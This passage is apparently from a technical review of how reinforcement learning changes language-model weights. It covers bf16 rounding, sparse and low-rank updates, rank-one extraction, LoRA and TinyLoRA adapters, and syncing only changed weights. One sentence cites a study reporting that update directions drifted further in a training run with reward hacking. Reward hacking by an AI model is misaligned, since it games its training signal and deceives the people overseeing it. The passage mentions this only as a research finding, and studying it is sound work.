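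The source of the training text may still matter because it could affect the direction of the steps. Example texts in an unfamiliar style might push many weights the same way at every step, so the changes add up and cross rounding boundaries. A model's own answers, some with positive advantages and some with negative ones, might push the same weights back and forth. This would fit Mukherjee and colleagues' table without requiring most weights to have zero gradients. It remains a guess until someone varies the text while holding the learning rate and number of steps fixed, and measures how far the master weights move.

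Miahi and Belilovsky ran one weak test of whether the training data affect how many weights change. They trained the model on answers it had written up to 31 steps earlier, and more than 98.5 per cent of the bf16 weights still stayed the same at each step. But at such small learning rates, a model probably writes much as it did 31 steps earlier, so the answers may have been too familiar to make a difference.

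### Were 70 per cent of the weights never touched?

Mukherjee and colleagues described the roughly 70 per cent of weights that never changed in their PRIME run as "untouched" throughout training. This description seems to contradict the finding that nearly every weight has a non-zero gradient at nearly every step.

The findings conflict because Miahi and Belilovsky recorded gradients, while Mukherjee and colleagues compared saved bf16 checkpoints, using their usual tolerance. In the worked example, a checkpoint saved after 20 steps would show no change to a weight that had moved 20 times. The checkpoint evidence supports the narrower claim that about 70 per cent of the weights never showed a bf16 change large enough to exceed the tolerance at any saved checkpoint. The gradient counts come from other models trained with GRPO, so they don't prove the same for the PRIME run. Still, PRIME ran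 on software called verl, which, according to *The Path Not Taken*, keeps the optimizer's running averages in 32 bits, so its hidden changes probably had the same cause.

The model computes its answers with the bf16 copy of the weights, so a change in the master copy has no effect on those answers until it crosses a rounding boundary. The optimizer adjusts nearly every weight in the master copy, but most weights in the bf16 model that people use stay the same. This may also explain why freezing the unchanged weights did so little harm in the retraining experiment by Mukherjee and colleagues, since the ordinary run was already computing with the old values of most of those weights.

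Updates too small to change a bf16 weight individually can add up only if the software keeps a higher-precision master copy of the weights. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* measured the effect of losing these updates in models that control robots. In the runs without a full master copy, at least 79 per cent of the updates to bf16 weights vanished at every check. When trained at a low learning rate, one small model, SmolVLA, succeeded at 4.3 per cent of its simulated tasks without a 32-bit copy and 49.3 per cent with one. At its default learning rate, which is ten times higher, the figures were 59.3 and 69.5 per cent. These models learned from demonstrations instead of rewards, but the results show that such small updates can account for most of what a model learns.

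### The three-gate theory

*The Path Not Taken* argues that precision alone cannot explain the sparsity, because small changes accumulate in a master copy of the weights. If every weight drifted steadily, a long run would eventually change them all. The paper concludes that RL must consistently favour some weights over others.

That argument is much weaker if weights drift randomly than if they drift steadily. One of the paper's runs made 1,280 updates at a learning rate of 0.000001. A weight of 0.02 that moved by the full learning rate in one direction each time would travel 0.00128, enough to pass about ten bf16 values. If it moved up and down at random, it would typically end up 0.000036 from where it began, less than the 0.000061 needed to change its bf16 value. Noise and rounding could therefore leave a large share of weights unchanged, even if training didn't favor particular weights.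 They don't explain as easily why the changes fall in stripes, so the theory may be more useful for explaining where visible changes occur.

The theory describes three constraints, or gates, on each update: a KL anchor, the model's geometry and numerical precision.

The KL anchor limits the size of the update. RL raises and lowers the probabilities of answers that the model itself has sampled, and the clipping in GRPO and similar methods discourages large changes to those probabilities. One step should therefore leave the model's outputs close to what they were, even without an explicit KL penalty. *The Path Not Taken* turns this into a limit on the weights. If the KL divergence caused by a step is at most K, and K is small, then approximately

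‖Δ‖ ≤ √(2K / μ)

where ‖Δ‖ is the length of the update, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The number μ is a lower limit on how sensitive the model's outputs are to movement in the directions that the update uses. Halving the permitted change in output shrinks the maximum update by about 30 per cent.

This would help explain why removing the KL penalty hardly affected the sparsity. However, the limit becomes very loose when μ is small. A large model's weights can move in many directions without much effect on its outputs, and the KL anchor does little to restrict movement in those directions.

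The geometry gate concerns the direction of updates. A pretrained matrix amplifies some inputs much more than others. Singular value decomposition breaks the matrix into separate directions and gives each a strength, called its singular value. Moving the weights along the strongest directions tends to change the outputs sharply. According to the theory, the KL anchor therefore pushes RL updates towards flatter directions, where the same amount of movement changes the outputs less.

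The mathematics behind this gate limits how far the strongest k directions can turn:

sin θ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ / γ

Here θ is the largest angle through which they turn, ‖ΔW‖ is the most that the update can stretch an input of length 1, and γ is the gap between the k-th singular value and the next. No small update can turn strong, well-separated directions very far. An SFT update of the same size would obey the same limit, so the inequality doesn't show that RL prefers flat directions. The KL anchor also limits update size least in flat directions.

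*The Path Not Taken* compared RL and SFT versions of several Qwen models, including a 14-billion-weight pair with similar scores in mathematics. RL left the singular values almost the same and turned the strongest directions only slightly, while SFT changed both much more. The RL pattern also appeared in agents trained to search the web or write software, and in models trained with DPO. But the models with similar scores did not have updates of similar size, so some of the difference may be because SFT moved the weights further.

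The precision gate is the rounding effect described earlier, in which a stored weight changes only if its update exceeds about half the gap between neighboring bf16 values at that weight. In the theory, rounding makes an existing bias toward updating certain weights more visible. Hu and colleagues adopt the three-gate explanation for their own results, but their comparison of number formats tests only the precision gate.

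### Does RL avoid the principal weights?

Measuring the steepness of every direction in a large model would take too much computation, so *The Path Not Taken* uses principal weights as a stand-in. To find them, the paper rebuilds a weight matrix from only its strongest directions and selects the weights whose entries are largest in the result. It then measures what share of the weights changed by RL are principal. If half of the matrix's weights are principal and RL changes weights at random, about half of the changed weights should be principal.

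The actual share was consistently lower than expected by chance, and RL changed more of the smallest weights than expected. Both results fit the idea that RL steers away from the strongest directions, but rounding would produce much the same pattern. An entry that is large in the rebuilt matrix is often large in the original, and large weights must move further before a change appears in bf16. With steady steps of 0.000003, a weight of 0.04 takes about 40 steps to change and a weight of 0.005 takes about five.

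The researchers also excluded any principal weights that were among the smallest in the original matrix. The overlap with the weights RL changed then fell further, which they interpret as stronger avoidance of the principal weights. But the remaining weights are larger on average, and rounding hides more of the changes to larger weights. The overlap would therefore fall even if RL changed principal weights no differently from others of the same size.

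A training experiment has a similar problem. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-weight model while freezing different sets of weights, and tracked how far its outputs moved from those of the original. Training only the principal half gave the slowest progress. Training the non-principal weights together with the smallest ones, about 70 per cent of the total, followed the ordinary run closely and reached similar accuracy. This result is useful for choosing which weights to train, but it is weaker evidence for the geometry gate, because the principal half probably contained more of the large weights, whose changes take longest to show, and because the set that did better contained more weights.

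A fairer comparison would use principal and non-principal weights of the same size. It would be better still to measure their movement in the master copy, where a step of 0.000003 is visible regardless of the weight's size. If the principal weights moved less there too, rounding could not be the reason.

### What the rotation experiment tests

One test in *The Path Not Taken* altered the geometry of the weights directly. Attention works through several parallel units called heads. In each head, the value matrix prepares information from the tokens and the output matrix passes the result on. The researchers rotated what the value matrix produces and built the reverse rotation into the output matrix. The rotations cancel, so the model gives the same answers even though the individual weights in both matrices are different. They also reordered the heads in a way that preserved the answers.

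They applied both operations to layer 20 of Qwen3-4B-Base and only the rotation to layer 25, then trained the altered model with RL. In the unaltered layers, the positions of the changed weights overlapped strongly with those from an ordinary run. In the two altered layers, the overlap fell to chance. They call this strong causal evidence that the pretrained model's geometry determines which weights change.

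This is good evidence that the arrangement of the pretrained weights matters. But the rotation is a problem because it changes the sizes of individual weights as well as the geometry. For example, if one row of a value matrix contains the weights 0.020 and 0.001, rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives about 0.0148 and −0.0134.

| | Weight | Steady steps of 0.000003 needed for a bf16 change |
|---|---|---|
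| Before rotation | 0.020 | about 20 |
| Before rotation | 0.001 | 2 |
| After rotation | 0.0148 | about 10 |
| After rotation | −0.0134 | about 10 |

The second weight changes far more easily than the first before the rotation, but afterwards the two are about equally hard to change. Across a full matrix, the rotation mixes many weights, so the small, easily changed ones move to new positions or disappear. Rounding alone would then be enough to make the old pattern of changes disappear too.

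Adam scales the step for each weight separately, so rotating a weight matrix doesn't just rotate the steps Adam takes. The rotated model starts with the same answers but can train differently for reasons unrelated to steep or flat directions.

Shuffling the heads avoids the problem of weight size because it moves the weights without changing their values. But comparing the original positions would show less overlap even if training affected every weight exactly as before. A researcher would have to restore the heads' order before comparing, and would then expect the overlap to return under either explanation.

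So the rotation experiment cannot separate the effect of geometry from that of weight size. Repeating it with the master copy would help if the researcher also compared how far individual weights moved and accounted for Adam's behaviour. For now, rounding is the better-supported explanation for why so many weights appear unchanged. It is still unclear whether something about RL itself also steers updates away from the strongest directions.

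### Sending only the changed weights

Rounding is useful in practice whatever the answer to this question. Large RL systems often use one group of machines to train the model and another to generate answers. The training machines have to keep sending new weights to the others so that the answers come from a recent version of the model. A full copy of a 7-billion-weight model in bf16 takes up 14 gigabytes.

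Miahi and Belilovsky built a system called PULSESync that sends only the weights whose bf16 values have changed. The trainer compares its latest bf16 copy with the previous one, lists the position and new value of each changed weight, and compresses the list. The receiving machine writes the new values over the old ones. Rounding errors don't build up because the list contains the new values rather than differences. A checksum confirms that both machines hold identical bf16 weights.

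They used PULSESync to train 7-billion-weight models over the public internet, with volunteers' machines generating the answers. The average transfer was 108 megabytes, about 130 times smaller than the full model. At the trainer's connection speed of about 400 megabits per second, sending an update of that size takes roughly two seconds, while sending the full model takes nearly five minutes. Accuracy rose by about 50 percentage points in both mathematics and programming. These runs used a learning rate of 0.000001. At 0.000003, more weights change at each step, and transfers were about 79 times smaller than the full model.

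A system that sends 1 per cent of the weights must also send their positions, so traffic may not fall 100-fold. In tests by Hu and colleagues, the lists of weights and positions were 32 to 54 times smaller than the full models before compression and about 60 to 101 times smaller afterwards, with only the best case passing 100-fold. Over 500 training steps, rewards in a 30-billion-weight model were almost the same with these lists as with full transfers.

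Skipping entire matrices would be simpler but would save very little, because only 5 to 6 per cent of that model's weight blocks were completely unchanged at a typical update. The model uses a mixture of experts, sending each token through only a few of its many specialised sub-networks. Even so, 98 per cent of the experts' weight blocks changed at every one of ten consecutive updates.

Splitting training among several trainers is harder, because each needs to learn from changes that are still too small to appear in bf16. In Miahi and Belilovsky's second system, PULSELoCo, each trainer makes several updates on its own, then sends the changes large enough to alter a bf16 value. It saves the rest in 32-bit form and adds them to its next batch. On the 7-billion-weight model, this cut traffic more than 17-fold compared with sending every change at the same intervals. The trained models performed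 about as well, although some learned more slowly at first, while their saved changes were still accumulating.

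## If the update has full rank, why can a rank-one adapter replace it?

Mukherjee and colleagues also measured the rank of the updates in four of their models, two trained with RL and two with preference methods. Each model's average rank across its matrices was between 99.2 and 99.8 per cent of the maximum, so the sparse updates spanned nearly every available direction. Yet Thinking Machines matched full fine-tuning in mathematics with rank-one adapters.

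It helps to separate three claims that are easy to run together:

- the update that full fine-tuning produces is nearly low-rank
- some low-rank update would work about as well
- RL can find such an update when training allows nothing else.

A successful rank-one adapter proves that a low-rank substitute exists. It doesn't reveal anything about the update that full fine-tuning would have produced.

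### What exact rank leaves out

Exact rank counts every direction, however weak. Take the earlier 4-by-4 table of rank one and add 0.01 to each diagonal entry as a stand-in for rounding error:

```
1.01   −1      2      1
2      −1.99   4      2
3      −3      6.01   3
4      −4      8      4.01
```

No row is now a linear combination of the others, so the rank has risen from 1 to 4, the maximum. But the singular values, which measure the strength of each direction, are about 14.5, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.006. Researchers often compare directions by energy, the square of the singular value, because the energies add up to the sum of the matrix's squared entries. The leading direction holds more than 99.999 per cent of the energy. Dropping the other three would change no entry by more than 0.01.

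Stable rank measures this difference. It is the total energy divided by the energy of the strongest direction, so it is barely above 1 for this matrix and 4 for a matrix with four equally strong directions.

Measured rank also depends on how small a singular value must be to count as zero. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, points out that Mukherjee and colleagues don't state their cutoff. When Altaf counted the singular values that were at least 1 per cent of the largest, random noise had 99.6 per cent of full rank, and an SFT update to a model with 0.5 billion weights had nearly as much, at 97.3 per cent. But the update's stable rank was only 9.7 per cent of the maximum, compared with 43.6 per cent for the noise.

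The earlier distinction between sparse and low-rank also holds for random matrices. *GeoRA* (2026) reports that sparse random matrices had almost the same distribution of singular values as dense ones.

### Is the real update nearly rank-one?

RL updates don't look like the 4-by-4 example, so it doesn't solve the puzzle. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) examined a model trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On average, the leading direction accounted for 19.3 per cent of the update's norm, or only about 4 per cent of its energy (the square of the norm).

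*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the leading direction holds less than half of the energy. In the updates examined, one singular value stands out above a long tail of smaller ones.

Some of that tail may be rounding error. Altaf measured the weight update from the RL stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, and found that its rank was 92 per cent of the maximum. But 52 per cent of the update's entries were exactly zero, and only 3 per cent of its directions were stronger than simulated bf16 rounding could produce. Its stable rank was 1.3 per cent of the maximum, compared with 33.6 per cent for noise. Altaf draws no conclusion about preference training or RL from this update because it was so small, less than half a per cent of the size of the weights.

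A few strong directions on top of a long tail is therefore a fair description of these updates. "Nearly rank-one" is not.

A strong direction also doesn't necessarily contain what the model learned. Altaf trained a small model with DPO on real preferences, then repeated the training after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs, which left no overall preference to learn. The first model favoured the preferred answer in 65 per cent of new pairs and the second in 51 per cent, about chance. Yet their updates had almost the same stable rank, and their 16 strongest directions overlapped about as much as those of two runs on the real preferences. Training on text with scrambled word order produced the most concentrated update.

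Measuring the whole weight matrix is even less informative than measuring the update. *GRRR* (2026) reports that SFT and RL both leave a model's singular values almost unchanged. Altaf found that a random update can do the same while badly damaging the model. Adding a random update to Qwen3-0.6B, as large as the one from its real post-training, changed a common measure of its weights' rank by only half a per cent but reduced its accuracy on GSM8K from 59.5 per cent to about 5 per cent. Finding out what a direction does requires testing it in a model.

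### Extracting one direction from a finished update

Cai and colleagues ran that test. For each weight matrix, they:

1. subtracted the weights before training from the weights after, which gives the update ΔW
2. kept only its strongest direction, ΔW₁ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, where σ₁ is the largest singular value, u₁ is a column and v₁ᵀ is a row
3. multiplied ΔW₁ by ‖ΔW‖ / ‖ΔW₁‖, so that it had the same norm as the full update
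4. added the result to the original matrix.

For each input, the new part of the matrix adds a multiple of u₁ to the output, and the multiple is larger when the input matches v₁ more closely.

The rank-one models averaged 99.17 per cent of the fully trained models' accuracy on tests that were mostly in mathematics. The models had between 7 billion and 32 billion weights, and their training methods included GRPO, DAPO and PPO, an older policy-gradient method. The paper's abstract lists eight models and seven training algorithms, while its introduction lists 13 and ten. Another model, with 4 billion weights, learned a simplified form of poker by playing against itself. The fully trained model won 65 per cent of its games against another language model, and the rank-one version won 62 per cent.

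The abstract describes this as recovering over 99 per cent of the performance gains, which overstates the result. The measure divides the rank-one model's accuracy by the fully trained model's accuracy, so it includes accuracy the model had before training. For example, in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), training raised Qwen3-8B-Base from 73.9 to 88.5 per cent on the MATH competition problems. The untrained model would already score 84 per cent on this measure, and a rank-one model that scored 99 per cent would have recovered about 94 per cent of the gain.

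The rescaling in step 3 matters more. If the leading direction makes up 19.3 per cent of the norm, matching the full update's norm makes it about five times stronger. The rank-one update therefore goes much further along the leading direction than training did, so the result is not the trained model with its weaker directions removed. Cai and colleagues got the best accuracy at about 0.7 times the full rescaling, which is still more than three times the direction's original strength. Ye and colleagues write that the direction would have too little effect without the rescaling.

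The experiment is good evidence that a rank-one substitute exists and that one can extract its direction from a finished update, but much weaker evidence that this direction, at its original strength, produced the trained model's gains. Cai and colleagues also tested other strong directions individually, and some improved reasoning substantially, though none did as well as the leading one.

### Is this special to RL?

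Cai and colleagues say the result is specific to reinforcement learning, because SFT and ordinary distillation, in which a model learns from another model's answers, failed the same test. The MATH-500 accuracies below are percentages of the fully trained model's accuracy.

| Training | Average norm of update | Leading direction's share of norm (%) | Accuracy with one direction (%) | Accuracy with strongest 10% of directions (%) | Accuracy with strongest 90% of directions (%) |
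|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 0.01 | 19.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.4 | 62.3 | 74.5 | 93.3 |
| Distillation on the model's own answers | 1.46 | 10.5 | 56.4 | 71.5 | 89.3 |
| SFT | 10.75 | 7.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 46.8 |
| Distillation on another model's answers | 21.24 | 12.6 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 23.3 |

Losing the gains from SFT can't by itself explain a result as low as 2.5 per cent. The SFT run started from Qwen3-8B-Base, which solves most MATH problems without further training, so adding the single direction must have broken the model. That isn't surprising, because the SFT update was about a thousand times larger than the DAPO update, and the rescaling made its leading direction about 13 times stronger.

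In this table, accuracy with one direction falls steadily as the update gets larger. It doesn't follow the leading direction's share, since distillation on another model's answers has the second-highest share but the worst accuracy. The SFT run also used ten times the learning rate of the RL runs, so a fairer test would compare SFT and RL updates of the same size.

The last column is also odd, because removing only the weakest tenth of the SFT model's directions cost it more than half of its accuracy. Altaf removed the weakest 17 per cent of directions from Qwen3-0.6B's post-training update, which held about 1 per cent of the update's energy, and accuracy on 300 GSM8K problems didn't measurably change. The models and tests differ, but the SFT comparison deserves less trust than the RL result.

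### What the rank-one model loses

A model can keep its mathematics score while getting worse at other tasks. Ye and colleagues extracted the leading direction from five RL-trained models and tested the models on instruction following, general knowledge and multiple-choice safety questions. Four of the five got worse on nearly every test. A 32-billion-weight model trained with DAPO fell from 53.4 to 46.7 per cent on instruction following and from 86.6 to 82.2 per cent on safety. The fifth model improved on knowledge and safety, but its training had also included SFT.

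Ye and colleagues conclude that the weaker directions preserve the model's other abilities, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the original model had most of those abilities before RL. Removing part of the update should, if anything, bring the model closer to the original. Yet one of the rank-one models scored 73.2 per cent on safety, below both its fully trained version (77.4) and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (78.3), which was probably its starting point. The likelier cause of such losses is that the leading direction is several times stronger than training made it. Testing the leading direction at its original strength would help to settle this.

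### Does the leading direction grow in a straight line?

Cai and colleagues also followed u₁ through training and reported that it changes almost linearly with the model's accuracy, with an average R² of 0.914 (1 is a perfect fit). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because each u₁ has thousands of coordinates and their method searches for the combination that best tracks accuracy. With far fewer checkpoints than coordinates, the method could find a close fit even in random numbers.

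A better test is to predict the final rank-one update from the first part of a run, as the AlphaRL method does. After 40 per cent of training, its predicted updates brought three versions of Qwen3-8B-Base to between 95 and 100 per cent of the average accuracy they had at the end of training. AlphaRL used MATH-500 scores to make the predictions, so MATH-500 was not an independent test.

Two later studies disagree about whether updates follow a straight line during training. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, fitted a line to the leading direction at ten checkpoints and used it to predict the next five. For more than half of the updates, the prediction was worse than guessing the average. Wei and colleagues found nearly straight lines in most matrices, with R² above 0.98, and predicted final models from the first 15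 to 20 per cent of training. Their predicted models scored within about 1 percentage point of the fully trained ones on MATH. In the same comparison, AlphaRL recovered 76 to 82 per cent of the gain.

"Rank-one" has another meaning in Wei and colleagues' paper. They flattened each checkpoint's update into one long row, stacked the rows, and took the leading direction of the stack. If the stack has rank one, the weights move along a single line during training, but the update can still have full rank as a matrix. The earlier diagonal update, for example, would form a rank-one stack if it doubled in size from one checkpoint to the next. Their result is therefore evidence that training is predictable, but not that the updates have low rank.

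This may also explain part of the disagreement about linearity. Wei and colleagues measured movement along one fixed direction, while Chen and colleagues recomputed the leading direction at every checkpoint, so that direction could change during training. How much it changes may depend on what the model is learning. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that the leading directions drifted further in a run with reward hacking than in a clean one.

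### Imitating an RL-trained model with a small adapter

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, looked for a low-rank substitute without taking the finished update apart. They attached a rank-32 adapter to the attention matrices of an untrained model and trained it to imitate an RL-trained version of the same model. The RL-trained model, called the teacher, first wrote answers to 100 randomly chosen problems. The adapter then learned to reproduce the teacher's probabilities at every token, by minimising

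Σₜ D_KL(π_teacher ‖ π_adapted)

where t runs over the tokens in the teacher's answers.

They tried this with four pairs of Qwen models with 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. The adapters matched their teachers' accuracy on MATH-500 and GSM8K with 0.27 to 0.49 per cent as many parameters as the full models. The adapters learned from the teachers' behaviour, so their success didn't depend on rescaling any part of the teachers' updates.

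Training these adapters was much easier than RL, though. They were given a full set of target probabilities at every token, while a model in RL has to find good answers from a score for each answer it tries. Akgül and colleagues make this distinction too. Their experiment shows that a small adapter can represent what these models learned from RL, at least as measured by two mathematics tests. It doesn't show that RL could have found that adapter, and rank 32 is still much higher than rank one.

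### A few uncertain tokens

Akgül and colleagues think small adapters are enough because RL changes few of the model's token choices. They had each model, before RL, write answers to MATH-500 problems, always taking its most probable token. At every position, they checked which token the RL-trained teacher rated most probable after the same text.

| Model and RL method | Teacher preferred another of the model's top five tokens (%) | Teacher preferred a token outside the top five (%) | Average rank of teacher's token |
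|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 2.09 | 0.02 | 2.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 1.03 | 0.01 | 2.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 3.96 | 0.12 | 2.39 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 2.29 | 0.02 | 2.25 |

The models disagreed at roughly 1 to 4 per cent of positions, and the teacher's choice was usually the untrained model's second or third. The paper's text says the teacher's choice was always in the untrained model's top five, but its table shows occasional exceptions. The models disagreed mostly where the untrained model was unsure. Entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens, was 8 to 13 times higher where the models disagreed than elsewhere.

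To test whether these tokens caused the higher accuracy, the researchers let the untrained model write and replaced its token with the teacher's wherever the two disagreed. This matched the teacher's accuracy exactly, which was almost certain to happen because replacing every disagreement reproduces the teacher's own answer. The control, which inserted random alternatives from the model's top 20 tokens, did no better than the untrained model and often did worse. This is also weak evidence, because a random token can easily ruin a calculation.

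A second, more informative version of the test used the teacher's token only where the two models disagreed and the untrained model's entropy was above a fixed threshold. These substitutions affected 1.2 to 8.3 per cent of tokens. They matched the teacher's performance for the 7-billion-weight GRPO model, came close for the PPO model, and recovered part of the gain for the other two.

Cai and colleagues found something similar with their rank-one models. The tokens that RL promoted were often words that mark a turn in the reasoning, such as "Wait" and "But", or words that open an answer, such as "Alright". When the untrained model continued from the first 20 tokens of a rank-one model's answer, it came close to the accuracy of the full RL-trained model. If getting better at math depends mainly on starting well and choosing the right continuation at a few points, the update may not need many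 directions. This evidence comes from models that could already solve many of the problems, so it may not apply to tasks where RL has to teach something new.

### Can RL find a low-rank update by itself?

The direct evidence comes from training adapters with RL, as Thinking Machines did. Ye and colleagues instead ran GRPO on all the weights, but every ten steps they replaced the accumulated update with its rescaled rank-one part and continued from there. Test accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle and on GSM8K stayed close to that of ordinary GRPO, although rewards during training were lower. Safety scores fell here too. RL can evidently make progress while repeatedly losing everything outside one direction per matrix, but the weights could still change in any direction within each block of ten steps.

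Ye and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect rank-one updates. For a matrix that turns an input x into an output, the gradient from a single token is

δxᵀ

where δ describes how the output should change. This is a column times a row, so its rank is one. However, a training step averages over thousands of tokens with different inputs, and the average can have a very high rank. SFT gradients have the same form, so the formula doesn't explain why RL would be different.

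RL seems to concentrate its changes further when an adapter restricts their rank. Chen and colleagues found that the leading direction was more dominant in adapter training than in full fine-tuning. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) reports an extreme case in a language model trained to play chess. RL could have used up to 32 directions in each of 280 matrices, but the average effective rank (a measure similar to stable rank) of the changes was only 2.5.

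It is unclear whether a rank-one adapter finds the same direction that one could extract after full fine-tuning. Ye and colleagues trained such an adapter with GRPO and report almost no similarity between its update and the extracted one. But their printed formula multiplies the matrices entry by entry and takes the norm of the result, which gives a value near zero even for identical matrices. For two identical 4,096-by-4,096 matrices whose entries are all the same size, it gives 1/4,096 instead of 1. Their comparison of angles doesn't have this problem. It shows that the adapter's column, which sets the direction of the output, was closer to the extracted column than its row was to the extracted row. The two updates may therefore push the model's output in partly similar directions while responding to different inputs.

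## How small can the trained part be before performance drops?

By 2024, researchers at Google had used RL to fine-tune language models by training only adapters, mainly to save memory and time. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on six datasets, covering summarisation, helpful and harmless replies, operating user interfaces and answering questions about images. The reward model was also trained with LoRA, on human preferences. The LoRA models did about as well as the fully fine-tuned ones, and RL with LoRA used up to 27 per cent less memory and ran up to 30 per cent faster.

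Adapters also made RLVR possible on a very small budget. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) trained adapters on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, using the data and rewards of three projects that had fully trained five versions of the same model. On six mathematics and science tests, the five Tina models averaged 48.2 to 50.6 per cent, compared with 41.6 to 48.7 for the fully trained models and 41.2 for the starting model. Training and testing the best Tina model cost about 9 dollars.

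These comparisons somewhat favor the adapters, because Wang and colleagues reported the checkpoint from each run that did best on the tests, while the rival models were finished releases. The 9 dollars also excludes the cost of finding the best checkpoint. Training and testing all the checkpoints in that run cost 31 dollars.

Rank made little difference in Tina, where Wang and colleagues tested adapters of rank 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. Average scores ranged from 47.0 to 48.9 per cent, with the best at rank 16. Scores on AIME 2024 ranged from 20.0 to 46.7 per cent across these runs, a difference of eight problems out of 30, so the differences in the averages could easily be noise. They didn't test ranks below 4.

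### Down to rank one

Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B with adapters of different ranks on GSM8K and on MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 is drawn. The MATH runs used about 10,000 problems, with 32 answers per problem. The researchers tried many learning rates for each adapter size and for full fine-tuning, then compared the best results. Every rank reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of RL. The rank-one adapter had about 3 million trainable parameters, or 0.04 per cent of the number in the full model.

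They chose Llama because Qwen's pretraining included data that improves mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what a Qwen model learns during RL. But they then also ran a larger test on Qwen3-8B-Base, using DeepMath, a bigger and harder problem set, with answers of up to 8,192 tokens. With the best learning rate for each size, the training curves were almost identical. Results were also similar on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, which were not in the training data. Both the adapted and the fully trained models began to produce longer solutions, with checks and corrections of earlier mistakes.

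In supervised fine-tuning on large datasets, by contrast, low-rank adapters matched full fine-tuning at first but then fell behind, and lower-rank adapters fell behind sooner. Thinking Machines had expected RL to need less adapter capacity because a reward carries far less information than a text.

The adapters needed a learning rate about ten times the rate for full fine-tuning, in both RL and SFT. A fit to SFT runs on 14 Llama and Qwen models gave a ratio of 9.8. In other studies, an adapter trained at the usual rate for a full model may learn so slowly that it looks too small for the task.

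Thinking Machines has no good explanation for the factor of ten. Its best theoretical estimate is the model's hidden size divided by 2α, which would be 64 for a hidden size of 4,096 and an α of 32. It has a partial explanation for why very short runs seem to need an even higher learning rate, about 15 times that of full fine-tuning. The matrix B starts at zero, and while it is small, changes to A have almost no effect on the product BA. The adapter therefore learns slowly at first and speeds up as B grows.

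Performance also depends on which matrices have adapters. Many early users of LoRA attached them only to the attention matrices. In RL on MATH, this worked less well than attaching them only to the feed-forward matrices, and attaching them to both did no better than feed-forward alone. The number of parameters doesn't explain the difference. In an SFT comparison on the same Llama model, attention adapters with 250 million parameters did worse than feed-forward adapters with 240 million.

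Akgül and colleagues' imitation experiment showed that an attention-only adapter can represent a good solution, so the difficulty may be finding that solution from rewards.

LoRA also saves computation. For each weight matrix, full fine-tuning needs three multiplications of similar size: one to compute the output, one to pass the gradient back to the previous layer, and one to compute the gradient of the weights. LoRA replaces the third with much smaller multiplications, so it needs slightly more than two-thirds as much arithmetic as full fine-tuning.

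### Training fewer numbers than a rank-one adapter has

A rank-one adapter still needs a column and a row for every matrix, which adds up to millions of numbers in a large model. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, get below this with a method called TinyLoRA. It takes most of the adapter from the pretrained model itself and leaves very little to train:

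1. For each weight matrix W, singular value decomposition finds the r strongest directions. These give three frozen matrices: V for the directions in the input, U for the directions in the output, and Σ for their strengths.
2. A random number generator produces u small matrices, P₁ to P_u, each with r rows and r columns. They stay frozen too.
3. Training adjusts only a short list of numbers, v₁ to v_u, which sets how much of each random matrix to use.
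4. Several matrices, or all of them, can share the same list.

The adapted matrix is

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

Suppose r and u are both 2, and the random matrices are

```
P₁ =  0.5  −1.0        P₂ =  1.0   0.4
      0.2   0.8             −0.6   0.3
```

If training sets v₁ to 0.1 and v₂ to 0.2, the sum in the brackets is

```
 0.25  −0.02
−0.10   0.14
```

Vᵀ measures how well each input matches the two strongest input directions. The small matrix mixes those two measurements, and UΣ turns the result into a change in the output. Training can change the mixing only through v₁ and v₂.

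The main experiments kept two directions (r = 2). Keeping more made the results worse, perhaps because a few numbers are harder to adjust when each controls more directions at once. Morris and colleagues found it better to cut down to one number per matrix before making matrices share numbers. For sharing, grouping matrices by their depth in the model worked better than grouping by type.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 28 layers with seven adapted matrices each, or 196 in all. Of the adapter sizes tested, 196 parameters is enough for one per matrix, while with 13, each parameter is shared across about 15 matrices.

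Thirteen numbers in bf16 take up only 26 bytes, but the change they make to the model is not small or sparse. The added matrix has rank two and can alter every entry of W in every layer, so adjusting one number can change billions of weights together. The count of 13 also excludes the frozen directions, which contain a great deal of information about the pretrained model that training doesn't have to supply.

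### RL and SFT with thirteen numbers

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K with GRPO and with SFT. For each adapter size, they tried seven learning rates, averaged the results over three random seeds, and kept the best rate.

| Trained numbers | Accuracy after RL (%) | Accuracy after SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 76 | 76 |
| 13 | 91 | 83 |
| 120 | 95 | 84 |

Training a single parameter with RL improved accuracy by about 4 percentage points, while SFT worked best with at least a million trained parameters. Morris and colleagues attribute this difference to the training signal. They argue that SFT has to learn every feature of an example text because the features that matter aren't marked, whereas in RL the reward can be used to identify the features that go with correct answers.

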